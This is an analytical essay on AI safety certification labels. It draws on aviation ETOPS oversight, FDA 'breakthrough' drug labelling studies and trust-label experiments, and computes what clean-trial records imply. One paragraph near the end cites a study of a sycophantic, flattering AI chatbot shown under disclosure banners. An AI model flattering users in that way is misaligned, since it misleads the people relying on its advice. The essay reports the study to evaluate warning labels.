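Regulators also need a way to narrow permission. After approving an aircraft for ETOPS, the FAA monitors its shutdown rate across the world fleet. If the rate rises above the target, the FAA asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it. It can then order repairs or withdraw the approval.

The FAA is more cautious about penalising a single airline, because small fleets produce erratic rates. Ten twin-engine aircraft flying ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours a year. One shutdown gives them a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 hours, above the strictest limit of 0.01, and that shutdown stays in the average for a year. Even if their true rate were half the limit, they would have a 31% chance of at least one shutdown a year. The FAA therefore does not revoke an airline's approval solely because of a high rate. The airline has to investigate each shutdown and report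 its corrections. If several shutdowns have a common cause, or the airline's programme has a systemic problem, the FAA can shorten the permitted diversion time or revoke the approval.

The law firm would face the same choice. Suppose it permits one leak in a million conversations and has 300,000 conversations a month. If it suspended the assistant after any leak, it would suspend one that was exactly at the limit in 26% of months. If it waited for a second leak in the same month, it would suspend that assistant in only 4% of months, but it would fail to suspend one that leaked at ten times the limit in 20% of months. It could investigate after the first leak and suspend the assistant after the second, or sooner if the investigation finds a fault that is likely to recur. For a more serious harm, it should suspend the assistant immediately and accept the false alarms.

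A regulator can also make evidence or permission expire. The 12-month average for engine shutdowns drops the oldest month each time it adds a new one, so a bad year shows up even after ten good ones. The law firm could let its permission expire after the 30,000 conversations that its pilot supports. This works better than a fixed date because the review comes sooner if use grows faster. The permission should also end when the vendor retrains the model. Once permission expires, the vendor has to show why employees should keep using the assistant, so the firm doesn't have to find a reason to withdraw it.

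## Whether graded labels make people overconfident

When a permission expires, somebody at the law firm has to look at the evidence again. Most of the 500 employees will never look at it, and will instead use a label such as "Level 2", shown next to the assistant, to decide what to type in and how carefully to check the answers.

Those employees are overconfident if they believe the assistant is safer, or the evidence for its safety is stronger, than the record behind the label supports. Researchers can measure this by asking employees what they believe and comparing the answers with a calculation of what the record supports.

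### What the record supports

Suppose half of the systems whose vendors apply for a label have a harm rate of 0.1%, and the other half have a rate of 3%. A system earns the label by completing *n* trials without a failure. The share of label holders in the worse group is then:

0.97ⁿ / (0.97ⁿ + 0.999ⁿ)

| Clean trials required | Worse systems that pass | Better systems that pass | Label holders in the worse group | Average harm rate of label holders |
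|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 54% | 98% | 36% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 22% | 95% | 19% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 82% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

A reader might think that nine in ten label holders belong to the better group. If the label requires 20 trials, the true figure is 64%, and the reader is overconfident by 26 percentage points. If it requires 100 trials, the true figure is 95%, and the same reader is slightly too cautious. An experiment in which a label raises trust therefore doesn't show overconfidence unless the experimenter also knows how much trust the record deserved.

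As with any clean record, the share of label holders in the worse group also depends on the mix of applicants. If the label requires 20 trials, 6% of holders are in the worse group when 10% of applicants are, and 83% when 90% of applicants are. The issuer can estimate the mix later by following up on the systems it approved, but readers usually have only the label.

### A drug label with a known meaning

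Researchers can check readers' beliefs about a label most easily when the law defines it. Since 2012, the FDA has been able to designate a drug a "breakthrough" if it treats a serious condition and preliminary evidence suggests a substantial improvement over existing treatments. That evidence can be a surrogate marker, such as tumour shrinkage, used in place of the outcomes patients care about. According to *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies*, two-thirds of the approvals of breakthrough drugs between 2013 and 2023 relied on trials that measured surrogate markers. When the FDA gave a drug ordinary instead of accelerated approval on this evidence, it generally did not require the maker to confirm the benefit afterwards.

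In *A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language* (2015), Tamar Krishnamurti, Steven Woloshin, Lisa Schwartz and Baruch Fischhoff randomly assigned 597 American adults to read one of five descriptions of a lung cancer drug. Doyle reports in *FDA's 'breakthrough drug' terminology confuses the public* that the basic version described tumours shrinking in about half of the patients, an effect lasting seven months, and side effects including diarrhoea, nausea and vomiting. A second version added the word "promising", and a third added "breakthrough". The last two explained that continued approval "may be" or "is" contingent on further trials.

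Of the people who read only the facts, 11% rated the drug very or completely effective and 43% called the evidence strong or extremely strong. Adding either word raised these figures to 23–25% and 59–63%. The two words had about the same effect, though AJMC gives the higher number in each pair to "breakthrough" and the researchers' press release, in Medical Xpress' *Word 'breakthrough' dramatically affects perceptions of a new drug's effectiveness* (2015), lists the words in the opposite order.

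Because the facts were the same, the wording almost certainly caused the extra 16 to 20 points on strength of evidence, which means the label made some people overconfident. But 43% called thin evidence strong without any label, so most of the people who overrated it with a label would probably have done so anyway.

The explanations made people less likely to overestimate the evidence. Among people who read "breakthrough", 31% wrongly believed that the drug had been proven to save lives, compared with 16% of those who read that approval "may be" contingent and 10% of those who read that it "is". With about 120 people per version, the drop from 31% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 16% and 10% could easily be. The participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and had an average age of 36, so probably few of them had ever had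 to choose a cancer drug for themselves.

### Doctors and the same label

Experts did little better at first. In 2016, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published a survey answered by 692 of 1,148 American physicians. More than three quarters thought that a breakthrough designation meant high-quality evidence of superiority over current treatments, according to Deak's *What do doctors know about FDA drug approval standards*. Brennan's *Physicians Lack Understanding of What 'Breakthrough' Designation Means, Study Finds* (2016) reports that 70% also wrongly believed that ordinary approval requires an effect that is both statistically significant and clinically important.

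When asked to choose between two hypothetical drugs, 94% of the doctors chose the one called a breakthrough. That figure is hard to interpret because accounts of the other drug differ. Brennan describes it as identical apart from the name, but Deak says its description included a warning that it had not been shown to improve survival or symptoms. If the doctors saw that warning, some of them were responding to it rather than to the label.

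*Physician Perceptions of the FDA's Breakthrough Therapy Designation* (Paquin, Boudewyns and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey in which 2,126 physicians chose between a drug labelled a breakthrough and a rival described using the legal definition of a breakthrough drug. The labelled drug was chosen by 59%, which is 9 points above the even split expected if doctors saw no difference between the two. In the earlier survey, the label's advantage was 44 points. The share who knew that the designation needs only preliminary evidence rose from 45% to 65%.

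Doctors may have learned what the label means over those years, but the samples also differed. Kesselheim and colleagues sampled certified internists and specialists at random from a list. Paquin and colleagues used commercial panels, in which at most about a fifth of the people invited opened the survey, and they did not put the question about evidence to the 39% who had never heard of the designation. More than half of the oncologists said they knew the designation well, compared with 17% of primary care doctors, yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how they interpreted it or in which drug they chose.

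### Telling people what nobody knows

Cherla's *Communication of information about new cancer drugs* reports a study in which 1,105 American adults read about a woman with advanced lung cancer and a newly approved drug, then said whether they would take it in her place. Each then read one statement about a gap in the evidence, such as that the drug had only been shown to shrink tumours and that its effect on survival was unknown. When they answered again, the share willing to take the drug fell from 67% to 57%.

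The statement about tumour shrinkage had the largest effect, a fall of almost 15 points. A statement that the trials had been short had the smallest reported effect, 5 points, though the before and after percentages imply a fall of nearly 10.

The share of people who felt certain that the drug would work fell only from 37% to 35%. Most had not been certain before, so there was limited room for correction. They may have learned more about what "working" would mean than about the drug's chances. The study had no group that answered twice without reading a statement, so some of the change may come from being asked twice. It is also unclear whether the people who changed their minds were right to do so. Only one in ten patients in the woman's position survives five years, and some would reasonably take a drug on weak evidence.

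### What a name suggests to drivers

Car makers sell systems that steer and brake on motorways while the driver supervises. Engineers classify these systems as level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, which grades how much of the driving the car does, not how safely it drives. Buyers rarely know the scale and learn about a system mainly from its brand name.

In a survey published in 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety asked more than 2,000 drivers about the names of five driver-assistance systems, without identifying the makers or describing the systems. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any of the other names, which included "Traffic Jam Assist" and "Super Cruise". All five systems needed an attentive driver.

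The survey can't separate the effect of the name Autopilot from that of the product's reputation, because many drivers would have recognised the name as Tesla's and remembered what they had heard about it. It also recorded drivers' opinions rather than how they drove. Still, up to a third of drivers gave the same answer about the more modest names, so, as with the drug, much of the misplaced confidence does not depend on the boldest label.

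### Labels on AI products

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) asked 302 Swiss adults to rate their trust in an AI system from 0 to 100, before and after hearing that the system had earned the Digital Trust Label, a real certification mark. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses such as medical diagnosis and hiring, and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes uses such as music recommendations.

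Auditors award that label after checking 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. The reliability criteria cover things like keeping the service running, so a diagnostic system could meet all 35 and still be wrong too often. Some of the 12 people whom Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". The label was a good reason for patients to trust the system more with their data, but not to expect it to miss fewer tumours. Whether the extra nine points were overconfidence therefore depends on whether people were thinking of privacy or accuracy.

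de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments with a label for "trustworthy AI". In the second, 232 people rated hiring software on a seven-point scale. A simple label raised their trust in its competence by about 2 points, and a version that also listed seven EU principles for trustworthy AI raised it by about 2.6. The longer label named the standards but contained no test result, so readers gained confidence from words that added little about how well the software worked.

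In the third experiment, with 846 British adults, the label raised trust in the system's competence by a smaller 0.8 points. It also raised a score for the system's goodwill and integrity by 0.9. That score was based on six statements, including that the software "cares about my well-being", which no audit could establish.

However, *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which AI certification labels did not change trust, and describes a possible "tipping point" in trust above which a label adds nothing. That would fit the Swiss result, where the label helped most in the uses people trusted least, but it fits less well with de Almeida and colleagues' finding that the effect was about the same for hiring software as for music recommendations.

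All of these labels are pass marks. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, tested a graded label by showing 102 people an imaginary smart fridge and voice assistant with labels for low, intermediate or high data security and privacy. People trusted the products more when the level was higher. They trusted products with no label about as much as those at the intermediate level, so a low grade made them more cautious than no label did. A pass mark cannot have this effect because weak products never receive one.

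Her participants received an explanation of the scheme and saw all three levels, which makes the differences hard to miss. A shopper who sees one product marked "Level 1" may not know whether there are two levels or seven, or whether a high number is good. The products were also fictional and had no test record, so no rating of them could be too high or too low.

No published experiment appears to test whether graded safety labels make people overconfident about AI. Researchers could run one with the numbers in the first table. They would describe a scheme in which a known share of the labeled systems belong to a worse group. They would then randomly show each reader a pass mark, a level, or a level with the test results, and ask how many of 100 labeled systems are in the worse group. They would need roughly 170 readers per label design to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 15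 percentage points in the share of readers who guess too low.

### Who applies for a label

Overconfidence in a label does more harm if the label attracts bad systems. A vendor with something to hide may gain much more from a seal than one that customers already trust, so if the issuer checks carelessly, the seal can end up marking the worse products.

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman used separate data on website safety to check sites with privacy seals. Sites with the seal of TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. A competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements and seemed to mark slightly better sites.

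A stricter requirement can reverse the effect in the same way for AI systems. Suppose 10,000 systems are on the market and 1,000 of them have the 3% harm rate. The vendors of all 1,000 apply, but only 1,000 of the other 9,000 vendors do.

| Gate | Worse systems among label holders | Worse systems among all others |
|---|---|---|
| 20 clean trials | 36% | 5% |
| 100 clean trials | 5% | 11% |

With the weaker gate, buyers would do better to choose unlabelled systems. Yet de Almeida and colleagues found that people who had seen one labelled system trusted the competence of an unlabelled one less, by about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. When the issuer is lax, that reaction pushes buyers towards the labelled systems, which are more dangerous.

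Issuers that depend on applicants' fees have a reason to be lax, as do developers that rate their own models. Graded labels reduce the pressure to pass everyone, because the issuer can give a weak applicant a low grade instead of rejecting it, but the issuer may then face pressure over which grade to give.

Levels also give vendors a reason to stop testing once they reach a threshold. If the thresholds are 100 and 299 clean trials, a vendor that has completed 100 gains nothing from the next 198 and could lose its clean record in any of them. Stopping leaves the upper bound on its failure rate at 3%, when 98 more clean trials would have halved it. Vendors would benefit from every additional clean trial if the label showed the bound itself.

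### Levels compared with a single pass mark

Consider a scheme with two levels. A system gets level 1 after 20 clean trials and level 2 if it then completes another 80, and a system that fails the second stage keeps level 1. Out of 1,000 applicants, half of them in the worse group, and all attempting both stages, the results would be:

| Scheme | Label holders | Share in the worse group |
|---|---|---|
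| One pass mark at 20 trials | 762 | 36% |
| One pass mark at 100 trials | 476 | 5% |
| Two levels: level 2 | 476 | 5% |
| Two levels: level 1 only | 286 | 87% |

Levels are clearly better than the lenient pass mark for anyone who reads them. The lenient mark gives all 762 systems the same label, so a buyer can't tell that more than a third have much weaker evidence. The two-level scheme gives those systems a separate label.

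Levels give a badge to 286 systems that would get none under the strict pass mark, and most of those are bad. A vendor can truthfully advertise any of them as "certified". A buyer who hears only that word has a 36% chance of getting a worse system, compared with 5% under the strict pass mark. The case for levels therefore depends on how many buyers notice and understand the level number, which nobody has measured.

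To interpret a level 1 label, even a careful reader would need to know which vendors had attempted level 2. If every vendor stopped after 20 trials, 36% of level 1 systems would be in the worse group, but if every vendor continued to level 2, 87% of the systems left at level 1 would be. An issuer should therefore publish failed attempts at a higher level, just as it should publish retakes.

A provisional grade can still be useful. Woloshin told Fierce Pharma's *What does 'breakthrough' mean to docs and consumers?* that faster review of drugs for serious conditions is good if the FDA maintains its standards and is open about them, but he objected to the terminology. Joseph Ross and Rita Redberg went further in an editorial that Doyle quotes, asking Congress and the FDA to stop using words like "breakthrough" and to require better evidence. Avoiding such words for AI systems would take little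 effort, since few official schemes exist yet and their names are still undecided.

### What to put on the label

Neutral names have the best support, because the 2015 trial changed only one word and kept the facts the same. "Tested at stage 1" is safer than "verified" or "trusted". Small differences in format may matter too, since Pfeuffer's participants trusted a product more when the same level appeared in words rather than as a graphic.

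A short explanation also reduces overconfidence, at least for drugs, and it probably works best when it names the missing evidence. An employee can act on "Nobody has tested whether the assistant leaks files by email." General warnings seem weaker. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), some people chatted with a flattering AI system under a permanent banner that disclosed the flattery. The banner lowered their trust in the system's performance by about a tenth of a standard deviation and had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. A banner that only identified the system as AI did not measurably change people's opinion of it.

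Issuers may omit such explanations if they have the choice. Cherla, Woloshin and colleagues (2025) found in *New cancer drug approvals* that the FDA told clinicians about fewer than half of the important uncertainties in trials of cancer drugs approved from 2019 to 2022. A rule for AI labels should therefore specify which gaps in the evidence the issuer must disclose.

Readers could use the number of tests and the upper bound to calculate what the test record supports, but none of these experiments put those figures on a label. People interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) worried that technical measures would overwhelm or bore ordinary users. The law firm could restate the figures in plain language: "Testing found no leaks in 10,000 conversations, but this firm could still have three leaks a day." Its security staff would also need the full technical statement.

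Pfeuffer found that people gave unlabelled products a middling level of trust. British participants who saw no labelled system did much the same, rating the competence of software that explicitly had "not received a certification label" at 4.2 to 4.3 out of 7, just above the midpoint. An employee who saw a grade of "insufficient evidence" instead of no label would at least know that someone had assessed the product and could not tell whether it was safe. Regulators would have to test whether readers can distinguish that grade from a finding of danger.

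Expiry dates also reduce overconfidence, by removing a label once the evidence behind it no longer describes the system. The Digital Trust Label lasts three years, with two audits in that time. That may suit a stable service with settled rules for handling data, but a vendor that retrained its model every month would go through 36 versions before the label expired.
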